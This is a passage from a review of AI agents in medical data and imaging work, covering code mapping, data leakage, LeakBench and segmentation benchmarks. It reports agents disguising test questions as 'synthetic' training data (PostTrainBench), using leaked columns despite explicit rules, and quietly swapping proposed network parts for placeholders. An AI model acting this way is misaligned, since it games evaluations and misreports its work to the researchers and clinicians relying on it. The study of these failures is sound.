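Most tests from 2026 concern text and tables rather than image labels. In these tests, models map hospital records to shared standards, mainly SNOMED CT, OMOP and FHIR. SNOMED CT is a clinical vocabulary of more than 368,000 concepts with numeric codes, OMOP is a common layout and vocabulary for research databases, and FHIR is a standard for exchanging records.

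In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked three models for the SNOMED CT codes of marked passages in discharge summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, giving the right code for 45 percent of passages. About 14 percent of its codes did not exist, and the remaining 41 percent were real codes for the wrong concept. Some of the nonexistent codes were retired or came from another country's edition, so they could look familiar to a reader.

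The group then used a search to give the models five candidate codes for each passage. Nonexistent codes almost disappeared, but only 16 to 20 percent of the answers were right, presumably because the correct code was often missing from the candidates. The scores may understate the models' accuracy, because Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing product, and they used that product's output to build the reference answers. The pattern is still plausible, since looking up a code confirms that it exists but not that it is the right one.

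Search helps more when the agent controls it. In *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization*, Ahn, Wen and colleagues (2025) let an agent interpret a term (reading "CP" as "chest pain", for example), query OMOP's official vocabulary, and choose from the results. Without the search, the agent failed on all 48 drug names in the trial. Ten percent of its codes did not exist, and the rest belonged to concepts other than the ones it had named. With the search, all 48 codes were valid.

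In a further comparison of 142 terms from a Texas health system, medical experts judged 8.5 percent of the agent's mappings completely wrong, versus 24.6 percent of the human-made mappings already in use in the system's database.

Human mappings are an unreliable standard for grading agents. Dymshyts, Ostropolets and Schuemie (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Classification of ICD-10-CM to SNOMED Mappings*, used a model to grade 715 existing mental health mappings from US billing codes to SNOMED CT. The model labeled 71.3 percent as equal in meaning, 21.5 percent as too broad, and about 1 percent as mapped to a different condition. A medical reviewer corrected 17 of its labels. In Ahmed (2025), *Automated OMOP Concept Mapping Using Multi Agent Large Language Models*, the agents' leading candidates included the earlier human choice for 70 of 100 terms. Ahmed planned to show reviewers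 the human and agent mappings without revealing which was which, since either could be wrong.

Repeated runs can also produce different matches. In *Enabling interoperability across disparate health data sources using Large Language Models*, Ozonze, Okonor and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots from early 2025 to match the fields of several standards to FHIR, three times each. For OMOP, ChatGPT matched 88 percent of fields correctly at least once but only 34 percent all three times. If every hospital ran its own agent, the same field could be matched differently from one hospital to another. It is safer to make the table of matches once, save it, and have an ordinary program apply it everywhere.

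Good documentation helps models match fields. Riquelme-Tornel, Costa del Amo and Martínez-Costa (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Standardizing Clinical Data*, found that GPT-4o placed up to 80.6 percent of hospital fields correctly in FHIR, but 73 to 77 percent without the tables' descriptions and structure. Many errors were near misses in the part of FHIR that has adjacent fields such as the start and end of a stay. Written procedures also help. In *M4Bench* (2026), where agents derive clinical variables from hospital records, Claude Opus averaged 0.800 over 28 tasks, and 0.883 with a procedure to follow.

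*Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) tested more recent agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6, on converting eight neuroscience datasets to a common format. Most runs succeeded. In one failed run, the agent's own consistency check halted the conversion. The agent worked out the cause but ended its session before fixing the code. This failure is inconvenient but fairly safe, because it leaves no finished dataset for anyone to use by mistake.

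None of these tests repeats FedAgentBench's task of merging diagnostic image labels from several hospitals. Current agents would probably do much better at it, and they are unlikely to misinterpret "melanoma metastasis". But medical knowledge isn't enough to match undocumented codes and terms like "renal mass", because an agent can only get the missing information from the hospital.

### When no target fits

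An agent needs to be allowed to leave a class unmapped, as people often do. In *Assessing the Terminological Representation of Context Factors in Clinical Decision-Making*, two reviewers tried to map 189 concepts to SNOMED CT and found no suitable target for 18.5 percent. They had initially agreed on only 68.8 percent of the assignments. Diagnoses tend to be easier to map. In *Real-World Applicability of Multiple International Terminology Systems in Oncology*, nearly all of them had a match, and vague complaints such as "oozing" and "malfunction" caused the trouble.

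Imaging researchers leave labels out as well. *ORACLE-CT* (2026) tested a model with 30 labels for abdominal CT findings on AMOS, another public dataset, and used only the 10 AMOS labels that matched unambiguously. For scans from another hospital, two language models read the reports. When the models disagreed on a finding, the researchers marked it unknown and excluded the scan for that finding only.

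The alternative is to accept a broader target. The experts who set the reference answers for Lee and colleagues did this whenever no exact concept existed, and recorded that the match was inexact. This keeps more data but loses detail. *Bridging openEHR and OMOP* (2026) found that hospital record templates often held finer distinctions than the standard vocabularies could express. A broader target also has to be true of every case mapped to it. "Kidney tumour" is a safe broader class for clear cell carcinoma, but mapping "renal mass" to "malignant" is a guess.

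Models seldom decline to answer without being told to. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) reports a multi-site test in which a model answered registry questions from patient records. Across 4,214 answers, the model declined 1 percent of the time and was wrong 9 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues instructed their model to report the items it had left unmapped, which researchers then reviewed. This suited the errors they found, because omissions were more common than wrong matches.

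A stricter method takes the decision away from the model. In the pipeline that Sabbaghziarani and colleagues audited, the model proposes a mapping and cites its evidence, and a fixed program blocks any proposal that lacks decisive evidence and sends it to a person. This check is needed because a label can be right by luck. When Gemma4-12B, a small 2026 model, worked without a prior suggestion, its labels agreed with the reference in 86 percent of cases, but in 38 percent it tried to commit to a mapping that the evidence did not support.

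The strict rule blocked the model's diagnosis mapping for one cohort, which made all 157 people's records unusable, even though the mapping turned out to agree with the labels already in use. A short message to whoever holds the cohort's documentation would resolve this. Other columns might also help. Healthy controls should not be taking antipsychotics, so the dose column offers a clue to which code means schizophrenia.

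### A signed table and a count of classes

A mapping table is short enough for a clinician to read in full. A dataset of 100,000 skin images may have only 20 or 30 classes, and most dermatologists would immediately notice the error in a row that reads "melanoma metastasis, 100 images, benign". The table should give each site's original label, the number of images, the target label, whether the match is exact, and the evidence for it. The clinician signs a particular version of the table, and any later change by the agent needs a new signature.

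*Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool* used a reference table from Korean hospital networks. Five terminology experts and a physician reviewed the table at least twice, and two outside physicians then checked it.

In Kim and colleagues' study, human review raised the average accuracy of the matches from 86.7 to 95.9 percent. These figures exclude the hardest matches, which required a judgement about the research question. In one of the eight projects, accuracy stayed at 89.1 percent after review.

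Reviewers who use the same agent may still choose different codes. With an agent's suggestions, the three specialists in Lee and colleagues' study chose a correct first code for 86.8 percent of notes, up from 83.7 percent, and took about half the time. The agent alone was correct for 70.1 percent. The specialists always worked without the agent first, so practice may explain some of the gain. But the average overlap between their choices fell from 0.92 to 0.64 when they used the agent, on a scale where 1 means identical. For a multi-hospital project, this drop in agreement is a good reason to have one shared table instead of one per site.

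Comparing class frequencies across sites is a cheap further check. Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 skin images with the mix in the example above. With the correct table, 40 percent of a hospital's images are malignant; with metastases under "benign", 30 percent are. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 1000 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 1000) = 0.021,

so a gap of 0.10 is nearly five times as large as the typical chance variation, and someone should look into it. It may turn out to be genuine, since a cancer centre sees more cancer than a general clinic. With 10 metastases per hospital instead of 100, the gap would be about 0.01 and would pass for chance. The frequencies also match if one agent has made the same mistake for every site, or if it has reversed the codes in a cohort with equal numbers of patients and controls.

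Checking against the written reports can catch mistakes that all sites share. Yamagishi (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, had GPT-5.4 derive new labels from 24,434 chest CT reports and compared them with the existing labels in CT-RATE, a large public dataset. The two sets agreed on 96.4 percent of 439,812 labels, which left about 16,000 for radiologists to settle. In the skin cancer example, the pathology report would still contain the word "metastasis", whatever the agent had put in its table.

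## Test information that leaks into training

Once the images are converted and the labels matched, the agent splits the data into training, validation and test sets. Data leakage occurs when the model is developed using information from the test set or information that would be unavailable in real use. Wrong voxel spacing or a mirrored scan can leave the model's score unchanged, but leakage usually raises it. An agent that keeps any change that improves the score will therefore keep a leak, and the model will seem to perform well until doctors use it on new patients.

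### The same patient in training and test

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with 10 images each. The agent's code shuffles the 1,000 images and puts 800 in the training set and 200 in the test set. Every test image has nine others from the same patient, and each of these has a chance of about 0.2 of being in the test set too. The patient is absent from training only if all nine are in the test set, and the chance of that is about

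0.2⁹ = 0.0000005.

Almost every test image shows a patient who also has images in the training set, about seven on average. The code runs correctly and no file is in both sets, but the test provides almost no information about how well the model works on new patients.

When images of the same patient appear in both the training and test data, a model can do well on the test by recognising the patient. Images of one patient share anatomy, often come from the same scanner, and usually have the same diagnosis. If the model has learned to associate one patient's kidney shape with cancer, it will be right about that patient's other images, but the association won't help it diagnose new patients.

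The size of the effect depends on how alike the images are. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which randomly splitting brain MRI slices inflated test accuracy by 29 to 55 percent, and another that found inflation of up to 41 percent on tissue slides.

Splitting photographs of a patient's two eyes between training and test sets leaks much less information than splitting neighbouring MRI slices. Ullah and colleagues took 500 test patients and moved the left-eye photographs of 362 of them into the training set. They compared the resulting model with one trained on a patient-level split, using the same test images for both. On the right eyes of those 362 patients, the leaky model's AUC averaged 0.925, against 0.913 for the patient-level model. On the 138 patients with neither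 eye in training, the leaky model had no advantage (0.911 against 0.915). The gain appeared in all three repeats, but they tested only one for significance, and the gain in that one could have been due to chance. Neighbouring MRI slices are nearly identical, whereas a patient's two eyes differ, and about half of the disease cases in this dataset affected only one eye.

Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, measured how scores change when cells from the same person can appear in both the training and test sets. The data were 10,661 images of single blood cells from 73 people, some with leukaemia. With a random split, two standard classifiers reached AUCs of 0.920 and 0.916. When all of a person's cells were in the same set, the AUCs were 0.880 and 0.878. Both classifiers used features from a network trained on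 everyday photographs. Albzour expects a larger gap for networks trained on the cells themselves, because these could memorise a patient's staining, but did not test this.

Published results on the same dataset fit this pattern. Papers that split by image report F1 scores as high as 0.98 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms). Two papers that used the official test set report about 0.88 and 0.90, and Albzour's best model averaged 0.87 on 28 new patients. The papers also used different methods, so leakage may not explain the whole gap.

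Separating the patients did not make the estimate reliable either. One of the two classifiers fell from 0.880 in the patient-separated comparison to 0.744 on the 28 new patients, a drop more than three times as large as the leak's effect. The second figure comes from few patients, but the new images may also have differed from the old ones in ways that no split of the old images could reveal.

### When the identifiers are missing

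Moris and Orlando's workflow groups images by patient, specimen or slide if it finds identifiers, and otherwise splits them at random. It found slide identifiers for MIDOG25, a challenge on dividing tumour cells. It found none for PUMA (tissue images) or MILK10k (skin lesions), so it put a random 85 percent of the images in the training set and the rest in the validation set. The Aachen prototype follows much the same rule.

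In a public challenge, the organisers hold the real test set, so the fallback can only contaminate validation. The agent may then choose a model that recognises patients, but this will be apparent from the official score. In Moris and Orlando's study, scores fell by 0.04 to 0.09 between validation and the hidden test on the tasks split by image, and by 0.01 between validation and test on the task split by slide. Either leakage or harder hidden tests could explain the larger drops.

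A hospital that builds a model from its own archive has no organiser to hold back a test set. If the export has removed the patient numbers, the same fallback would also split the test images at random, and the final score would be too high without anything to show the error. Grouping by slide also prevents less leakage than grouping by patient, because one patient can have several slides.

When patient identifiers are missing, the safest response is to stop and ask the hospital for a neutral code for each patient, because the archive still has the original numbers. If that is impossible, *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) describes a better fallback than a random split. The study grouped near-identical images and kept each group in the same set. Two dissimilar images of one patient could still end up in different sets, so the study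 also repeated the analysis without the test cases that most resembled a training image.

Information can leak indirectly between training and test data even when identifiers are correct. In *Prompting is not enough* (2026), a language model rated each of 21 recordings of children's medical appointments after seeing a few labelled examples. Two patients had two recordings each. The code never used a recording as an example for itself, but in three cases it used the same patient's other recording.

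A second leak occurred when the researchers trained another model on the language model's saved predictions. In three of 19 rounds, labelled examples from the held-out test patient had influenced the saved predictions for the training patients. Those predictions were valid for their original purpose and leaked test information only when reused for training. Coding agents also save and reuse intermediate files, so an imaging agent could make the same mistake with image features computed under an earlier data split.

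### Near-duplicate images

Some datasets contain nearly identical images under different names. To find them, Nataraj, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*, shrank each image to a grey thumbnail of 64 by 64 pixels and searched for pairs with a correlation above 0.98. In BUSI, a public breast ultrasound dataset, 20 of the 78 test images nearly duplicated a training or validation image, probably because they showed the same patient. Of 681 colonoscopy test images, only one did.

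The BUSI split came with a published model, so anyone who reused it would have the same leak. The Aachen prototype adopts official splits wherever they exist. This is normally sensible because it makes results comparable, but the agent should still search for duplicates first.

The search may also pair two scans of an unchanged tumour. This would be harmful in cleaning, where the agent deletes duplicates, but it does no harm here because the agent only has to keep similar images on the same side of the split.

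Combining public datasets can also leak test images into training, because the datasets may share images. Nataraj and colleagues found that 55 of the 60 test images in one colonoscopy dataset, CVC-300, also appear in another, CVC-ColonDB. If an agent trained a model on CVC-ColonDB and used CVC-300 as an external test set, the model would already have been trained on 92 percent of the test images. Neither the dataset names nor a file listing would reveal the overlap.

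Agents can also create the duplicates themselves. Developers often enlarge a training set with rotated or brightened copies of each image. If the agent makes nine copies of every image before splitting the collection at random, nearly every test image will have another version of itself in the training set, by the same arithmetic as for the 100 patients above. The agent can avoid this by splitting the collection first and then copying only the training images.

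### Preprocessing before the split

Many preprocessing steps use statistics calculated from the data, such as average brightness. If the agent scales each scan by its own average, no information passes between scans, but if it uses the average of the whole dataset, the test images affect how the training images are scaled. With thousands of images, this usually changes the result very little.

Steps that use the labels are much more dangerous. If 50 patients each have a scan with 1,000 measurements of pure noise, the strongest correlation between any measurement and the diagnosis will typically be about 0.45 by chance. If the agent picks that measurement using all 50 patients and then splits the data, the measurement will seem to predict the diagnosis in the test set too, because the test patients' data were used to select it. The remedy for both kinds of step is to split the data first,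 calculate everything on the training set, and apply the result unchanged to the rest.

Agents don't always follow this order. *SemPipes* (2026) reports that several agent-written programs for tabular data combined the training and test sets before scaling values or filling in missing ones. It traces this practice to code from Kaggle, a data science competition site where the aim is to do well on one fixed test set. The paper gives examples from the published code of two agent systems but doesn't count how often this happened.

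*ML2B* (2025) used an automatic analysis to check 2,520 programs that language models had written for tabular tasks. The analysis flagged possible leaks in under 10 percent of them, and about 4 percent still looked suspect after review. The benchmark required functions that receive their data from outside, which probably made it harder to mix training and test data. No study appears to have counted leaks in imaging code written by agents. The rate could well be higher there, since most patients have many images, while most tables have one row per patient.

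### Choosing a model by its test score

A test set can leak without a single test image entering training. Suppose an agent builds 30 models, all of which are really right 80 percent of the time, and tries each on the same 100 test images. The standard error of each score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04.

If the errors are independent, the best of 30 scores is typically about two standard errors above the average, so the agent reports 88 percent. The real inflation is smaller because models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, but it grows as the agent tries more versions.

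The Aachen prototype prevents this leakage by withholding the test set until all 30 rounds are over. Moris and Orlando's workflow chose among up to 100 training runs per challenge by validation score alone. Researchers can still undo this protection if they see a disappointing test score, ask the agent for another 30 rounds and test again, because the test set then serves as a second validation set.

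### Information from after the diagnosis

A leak can also come from the patient's own record, if it includes information from after the point when doctors would use the model. Suppose the kidney model is meant to predict before surgery whether a tumour is malignant, but the folder also contains scans from after surgery. If surgeons remove the kidney more often when the tumour is malignant, the model can learn to predict malignancy from a missing kidney. This raises the test score, and a patient-level split doesn't prevent it.

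The chest drains in the Aachen group's pneumothorax images are a real case of leakage, because doctors usually insert a drain after diagnosing a pneumothorax. The images had no labels for drains, so the agent trained a drain detector on a small public dataset and used its output to make the pneumothorax model rely less on drains. Zhao and colleagues report that the partial correlation between pneumothorax and drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07. On images without drains from a hospital in Nagoya, the model's AUC rose from 0.701 to 0.898, so relying less on drains made the model better for the patients who need a diagnosis.

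Nataraj and colleagues found a more direct leak in models that use a short caption to help outline a lesion. In the colonoscopy data, a program had chosen the size word in each caption based on the reference mask, so "small" meant that the mask covered less than 8 percent of the image. The model therefore received part of the answer as an input. One published model averaged a Dice score of 0.77 with these captions and 0.63 with empty ones. The best method that did not use the test masks reached 0.75. An agent that adds automatic captions to a dataset could easily introduce the same leak.

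### LeakBench

The most thorough test of agents on late information uses tabular hospital records, not images. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, had agents build models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. Each task has a fixed prediction time, and an input is valid only if its value exists by then. An input that the agent derives from other columns is valid only if all its sources are:

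A(derived) = the minimum of A(source) over all sources,

where A is 1 for an input that is available in time and 0 for one that comes too late. If an agent combines age, blood pressure on arrival and length of stay into a "risk score", the values are 1, 1 and 0. The minimum is 0, so the score is invalid. Nobody knows the length of a stay until the patient leaves or dies.

The benchmark has three datasets. One is synthetic and imitates the summary page of Chinese hospital records, with a death rate of about 8 percent. Another, MIMIC-IV, holds 430,731 admissions from a single centre, with a death rate of 2.0 percent. The third covers 1.79 million admissions to 12 Chinese hospitals, with a death rate of 0.52 percent. Predictions are made at admission, except in MIMIC-IV, where they are made 24 hours later. The late columns include length of stay and procedures in all three datasets. They also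 include complications that arose during the stay in the Chinese and synthetic records, and later laboratory results in MIMIC-IV.

In the main experiment, each agent explored the synthetic data with Python, then chose its inputs and its type of model. Bao and colleagues ran four conditions in August, each adding something to the one before, and repeated the first two with newer models in September. The table shows the number of runs, out of ten, in which the agent used at least one late column.

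| Condition | DeepSeek V3, August | GPT-4o, August | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, September | GPT-6 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise AUC, with no prediction time given | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Also told to predict at admission and use nothing later | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Also warned that a verifier will check for leakage | 5 | 0 | not run | not run |
| Also given the verifier's findings and a chance to revise | 0 | 0 | not run | not run |

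The older models often broke an explicit rule, while the newer ones followed it every time. However, no violations in ten runs is still compatible with a true violation rate of up to 31 percent. The researchers tested Claude Fable 5.1 separately, in three chat runs per condition, and it used no late columns even without the rule. It confirmed that the columns raised the score, then left them out because they would not exist at admission. An earlier Claude model had leaked in all four of its unconstrained runs, but under a different set-up.

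A developer who looks only at AUC could easily miss these leaks. In MIMIC-IV, the late columns raised AUC by 0.07 but AUPRC by 0.38. AUPRC averages precision, the share of flagged patients who die, over all levels of sensitivity. On the synthetic data, a simple baseline agent had an apparent AUPRC of 0.45, which fell to 0.27 when the researchers refitted its model without the late columns. On the Chinese records, the AUPRC of an agent based on a small local model fell from 0.28 to 0.14.

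Removing the leak lowers precision much more than AUC because deaths are rare. In a group of 1,000 patients of whom 20 die, a model with the leak might flag 40 patients to find 16 of the deaths. Without the leak, it might have to flag 80 to find the same 16. False alarms would rise from 24 to 64 among the 980 survivors, or from about 2 to 7 percent, which barely changes AUC. But precision would fall from 40 to 20 percent, so doctors would respond to twice as many alerts for the same number of deaths.

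This failure can occur without a language model. Bao and colleagues also ran forward selection, a decades-old procedure that repeatedly adds whichever column most improves the validation score. It chose all three late columns in all ten runs, adding the first at the third step on average. Maximising AUPRC instead made no difference. The late columns do predict death in the validation data, so any method that selects columns only by their effect on the score will tend to select them.

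### Tracing each input to its source

Bao and colleagues' verifier is an ordinary program that checks where each input came from. It looks up the source columns the agent has declared and applies the availability rule. If the agent has computed a column without declaring its sources, the verifier treats the column as invalid. This check caught an early Claude run that had included a late column in a count of several features. Another check confirms that no patient is in both the training and test sets.

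In the simplest repair, the program deletes the invalid inputs and refits the model. This removed the leak in all ten synthetic runs, and the refitted model had an AUPRC of 0.277. An agent that revised its own work after the verifier identified the faults reached 0.269, so the language model did not improve the repair here.

Checking for suspicious column names works much less well. When the researchers gave the late columns harmless names, such as "severity_index" for length of stay, a name-based filter went from catching the leak in all ten runs to catching it in none. The verifier still caught it in all ten.

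An agent repairing a leak needs to know what is wrong. A small local model fixed its leak in all three runs when a message reminded it of the rule about prediction time, even without naming a column. It fixed none when told only that it had failed.

The verifier made no errors on 90 prepared submissions, but those contained only the kinds of leak it was designed to find. It accepts false declarations of sources. It also misses leaks inside the agent's preprocessing code, such as scaling over the whole dataset, unless they appear as declared inputs.

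For imaging, a similar program could compare the scan date in the DICOM header with the date of surgery and exclude postoperative kidney scans. Chest drains would be harder to handle because they are part of the image, all of which is available when the model reads it. The program could exclude those scans only if the hospital's records showed when each drain was inserted.

Bao and colleagues describe LeakBench as a testbed rather than a validated benchmark, because no independent experts have yet judged its rules or its list of late columns. The full logs of the August runs no longer exist. In September, nine of the 20 outputs in the first DeepSeek batch were unreadable. The researchers then allowed more steps, ran a second batch and used it as their main result. The readable outputs from the first batch showed the same pattern. The interfaces and settings changed between August and September,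 so the improvement may not come from the models alone.

### Whether this is reward hacking

LeakBench's subtitle calls the behaviour "reward hacking", which usually means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Bao and colleagues say they use the term descriptively, without claiming intent. It still fits the September results poorly, because the agents were told to maximise AUC and nobody had told them when the model would make its prediction. Forward selection, which has no understanding of the task, did the same thing. Bao and colleagues' other term for these runs, "objective misspecification", is more accurate. The August runs that used late columns despite the explicit rule come closer to reward hacking.

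The choice of term matters because the two problems have different remedies. If the request is incomplete, the person can add what is missing, and one added instruction was enough in all 20 September runs. Another instruction may not help when the agent ignores one it already has, so someone has to run a check that the agent can't skip. Incomplete requests don't fully excuse the agents, though, because an experienced statistician would have asked when the prediction takes place, and a clinician who asks an agent for a model may not know to specify this.

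*PostTrainBench* (2026) had agents train language models and used a separate language model to check their work for violations. The checking model flagged contaminated training data 23 times, across five agents. Some agents had added test questions to the training data and disguised them as "synthetic" examples. An incomplete request can't explain why they disguised the questions. An imaging agent that can open the test labels could do something similar, so blocking its access to the test set is safer than telling it not to look.

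### Public test data the language model has already seen

Withholding the test set doesn't help if the language model saw it during its own training. Public medical benchmarks have been online for years, often with their answers. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) audited four open models on three sets of questions about medical images that had been publicly available for three to seven years. It found some contamination, but also found that contamination is hard to prove. Two common detection methods gave the same warning signs for a fifth model, BLIP-2, which could not have shared the others' exposure to medical questions. Searching for similar images was more informative, but it shows only that the training and test images share sources, not that the model saw a particular test image.

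A language model's memory of test images matters most when the model itself answers questions about the images. A coding agent trains a separate model, which does not inherit that memory. The agent may still have memorized which designs won a public challenge, or may look them up, as Moris and Orlando's workflow does when it reads challenge reports. Other teams chose those designs partly by their test scores, so the agent benefits from the test set without opening it. The agent may also start from a network already trained on public images, including some from the test set.

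A hospital can largely avoid the problem by testing on scans that have never left its archive. Zhao and colleagues tested the pneumothorax model this way, using unpublished chest X-rays from Aachen and Nagoya.

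## Writing and training the model

Once the scans are converted, labelled and split, the agent needs a program that trains a model to outline the kidney tumour. A data scientist would normally start from one of the many that already exist. The agent can do the same or write its own. Either way, it makes a few choices that largely determine how good the model will be.

### What the agent chooses

The architecture is the arrangement of calculations that turns a scan into a mask. Most segmentation networks are variants of the U-Net, which shrinks the image in steps to capture the context around each voxel, then enlarges it to produce a sharp outline. A full CT scan rarely fits in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), so the agent also chooses the size of the blocks, or patches, that the network processes at one time. Patches that are too small contain pieces of tumour without the kidney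 around them.

The loss is the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Cross-entropy, a common loss, measures the error at each voxel separately. If a tumour fills 1,000 of a scan's 10 million voxels, a network that marks no tumour is right on 99.99 percent of them, so training on cross-entropy alone can lead to empty masks, with a Dice score of 0. Developers usually add a second term based on Dice, which ignores the voxels that both the predicted and reference masks leave blank.

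A network trained too briefly has not finished learning, and one trained for too long on few patients starts to memorise them. An agent with a fixed time budget is more likely to stop training too early, because ten short trials return more scores than one long one.

Finally, the agent selects the version to deliver, normally the one with the best validation score. For a classifier, it also sets the threshold above which the model raises an alarm. Zhao and colleagues reproduce the user guide that the Aachen prototype wrote for its pneumothorax model. At the default threshold, the model finds about 60 percent of cases and correctly clears 84 percent of the other images. According to the guide, the threshold favours specificity because a missed pneumothorax is more harmful than a false alarm. That is a reason to favour sensitivity, so either the threshold or the explanation is wrong.

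nnU-Net makes most of these choices by fixed rules. It measures the image sizes, voxel spacing and intensities in a dataset, then uses them to set the resampling, the patch size, the number of patches per training step and the depth of a U-Net. By default, its loss (cross-entropy plus Dice) and training schedule are the same for every dataset. It can't read a task description, but it is hard to beat. When Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Camyla*, compared up to 14 architectures on each of 31 new datasets, nnU-Net was the best on 16.

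### Results from December 2025 to November 2026

Agents did very badly in the first broad test. In December 2025, Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar (2025), in *ReX-MLE*, turned ten public imaging competitions into 20 challenges, from outlining stroke damage on MRI to finding and numbering diseased teeth on X-rays. Three agent systems (AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent) worked on each challenge for 24 hours with GPT-5, a powerful GPU and no human help. The benchmark ranks each agent against the ten best human entries, or fewer if fewer were public, and converts the rank to a percentile:

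percentile = 1 − (rank − 1) / number of human entries.

When an agent is ranked against ten human entries, first place gives 100 percent and eleventh gives 0. An agent at 0 therefore did worse than the ten best teams, though perhaps not worse than everyone who entered. The mean percentiles were 4.5 for ML-Master, 9.1 for AIDE and 12.2 for R&D-Agent.

The models' raw scores were very low. On CT scans of the aorta, no agent got a Dice score above 0.02, against a human reference of 0.92. On stroke damage, the best agent got 0.04, against 0.79. Yet 57 of the 60 runs produced a submission that the benchmark could score.

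Kenia and colleagues blame the agents' lack of medical imaging knowledge and engineering skill. The agents often overlooked nnU-Net and typically used only 10 to 20 percent of the GPU's memory. Advice didn't reliably help. When the agents received the winners' written reports in a side test on older competitions, AIDE's score on one segmentation task fell from 0.366 to 0. With 72 hours instead of 24 on four of the challenges, the other two agents improved, but AIDE's mean percentile fell from 16.5 to 6.25.

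Changing the language model sometimes made a large difference. ML-Master's Dice score for outlining stroke damage was 0.00 with GPT-5 and 0.65 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A program that outlines much of the damage is far more useful than one that outlines none, though Kenia and colleagues call such effects "second-order" because 0.65 reached only the 25th percentile.

Camyla, from April 2026, spares the agent much of the engineering by providing nnU-Net's data preparation, training and evaluation as three ready-made commands, so the agent mainly has to design the network. Gao and colleagues ran it twice on their 31 datasets, with a different language model proposing ideas each time. Camyla beat the best of the standard architectures on 18 datasets in one run and 22 in the other. These counts are generous because a dataset counted as a win if any attempt beat the baseline, and the runs averaged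 28 and 17 attempts per dataset. In the run with 22 wins, half of the wins were near-ties on Dice that Camyla won on boundary accuracy, and about half of the average gain in Dice came from a single lung CT dataset.

In the same study, general coding agents tried to work through 26 of the datasets using the commands' documentation. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 finished 18, and Codex with GPT-5.4 finished 12. Some agents also departed from their own plans. Gao and colleagues describe how a coding agent may replace a complicated part of a proposed network with a trivial placeholder. The program still trains and gets a score, and a reader of the results will conclude that the idea failed, although nobody has tried it.

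In July 2026, Liu and colleagues ran AMID on the 20 ReX-MLE challenges, using GPT-5.5 in Codex. AMID beat the best earlier agent on 19 challenges and tied on the other. It has several agents try different approaches, uses a separate reviewer to check each attempt, and then concentrates on the most promising approaches. For the dental challenge, it combined a standard object detector with rules about the order of teeth in the jaw, which raised average precision from 0.09 to 0.49.

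AMID matched or exceeded the human reference on four challenges: teeth, cells under a microscope, one of the two tasks on finding cell nuclei, and CT image quality. The human teams were scored on the competitions' hidden test sets, while the agents were scored on images held out from the public training data, which left them less data to train on. The comparison could therefore favor either side.

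In a task on improving ultrasound images, AMID scored 0.19 against a human reference of 0.91. It had rejected a slower but possibly better kind of network because the early results looked weak, an example of the bias towards short trials. In a task on identifying which connections exist between the brain's arteries, it ended up using the same vessel layout for every patient instead of reading each patient's layout from the CT. The submission was valid, but its answers were right 33 percent of the time.

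In August, Moris and Orlando reported results for their workflow, in which a researcher reviewed each stage but never had to edit the modelling code. The workflow placed sixth of 15 teams in both tracks of PUMA, the competition on tissue slides, and 31st of 125 entries in the skin lesion challenge. In PUMA, its Dice score for outlining tissue was 0.69, compared with 0.78 for the winner, and its F1 score for finding nuclei was 0.62, compared with 0.66. These scores are from official hidden test sets, so they are easier to interpret than AMID's. Each model took two to seven days, including waiting time.

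The strongest results came in November, when Cao and colleagues tested four recent agents, using Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 13 segmentation tasks. The agents worked without human help, a GPU or a pretrained network. The table shows how well their programs performed before the agents reviewed individual masks. As before, failed masks are those with a Dice below 0.5.

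| | nnU-Net | Agents, median run | Agents, best run | Failed masks, nnU-Net | Failed masks, agents' best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine 2D tasks, mean Dice | 0.605 | 0.574 | 0.602 | 25.8% | 24.0% |
| Four 3D tasks, mean Dice | 0.779 | 0.637 | 0.664 | 12.0% | 19.6% |

In 2D, the agents' best programs beat nnU-Net on three tasks and were slightly behind on six. In 3D, they reached only 85 percent of its Dice score and failed on many more masks. The lack of a GPU is one likely reason. The agents had eight hours on a CPU, while nnU-Net trained for a median of 27 hours on a GPU for each 3D task. Under the agents' limits, older methods without neural networks did slightly better in 3D (0.685) than the networks the agents trained. Nobody has yet tested the same agents on the 3D tasks with a day on a GPU, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain.

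Eight of the 13 tasks used data published after the agents' language models had finished training. On the 2D tasks in this group, the median run reached 96 percent of nnU-Net's Dice, compared with 92 percent on the older data, so memorisation of benchmarks doesn't explain the results.

### How much of the change is progress

The 0th percentile and 99 percent of specialist performance, reported less than a year apart, are not directly comparable because the first is a rank and the second is a ratio of scores. The Claude run with a Dice of 0.65 on stroke damage, for example, had 82 percent of the human reference score but still ranked near the bottom of the ten best entries. Cao and colleagues also compared their agents with nnU-Net run in the standard way, whereas ReX-MLE compared agents with competition winners, many of whom had spent months on one problem. None of Cao and colleagues' 13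 tasks is among the 20 in ReX-MLE.

Two ReX-MLE challenges allow a closer comparison, because Liu and colleagues also ran the older agents with GPT-5.5. The table shows results for one of these agents, R&D-Agent, alongside other results for the same challenges. "Scaffolding" means the software around the language model that organises its work.

| Scaffolding | Language model | Tissue outlines (Dice) | Diseased teeth (average precision) |
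|---|---|---|---|
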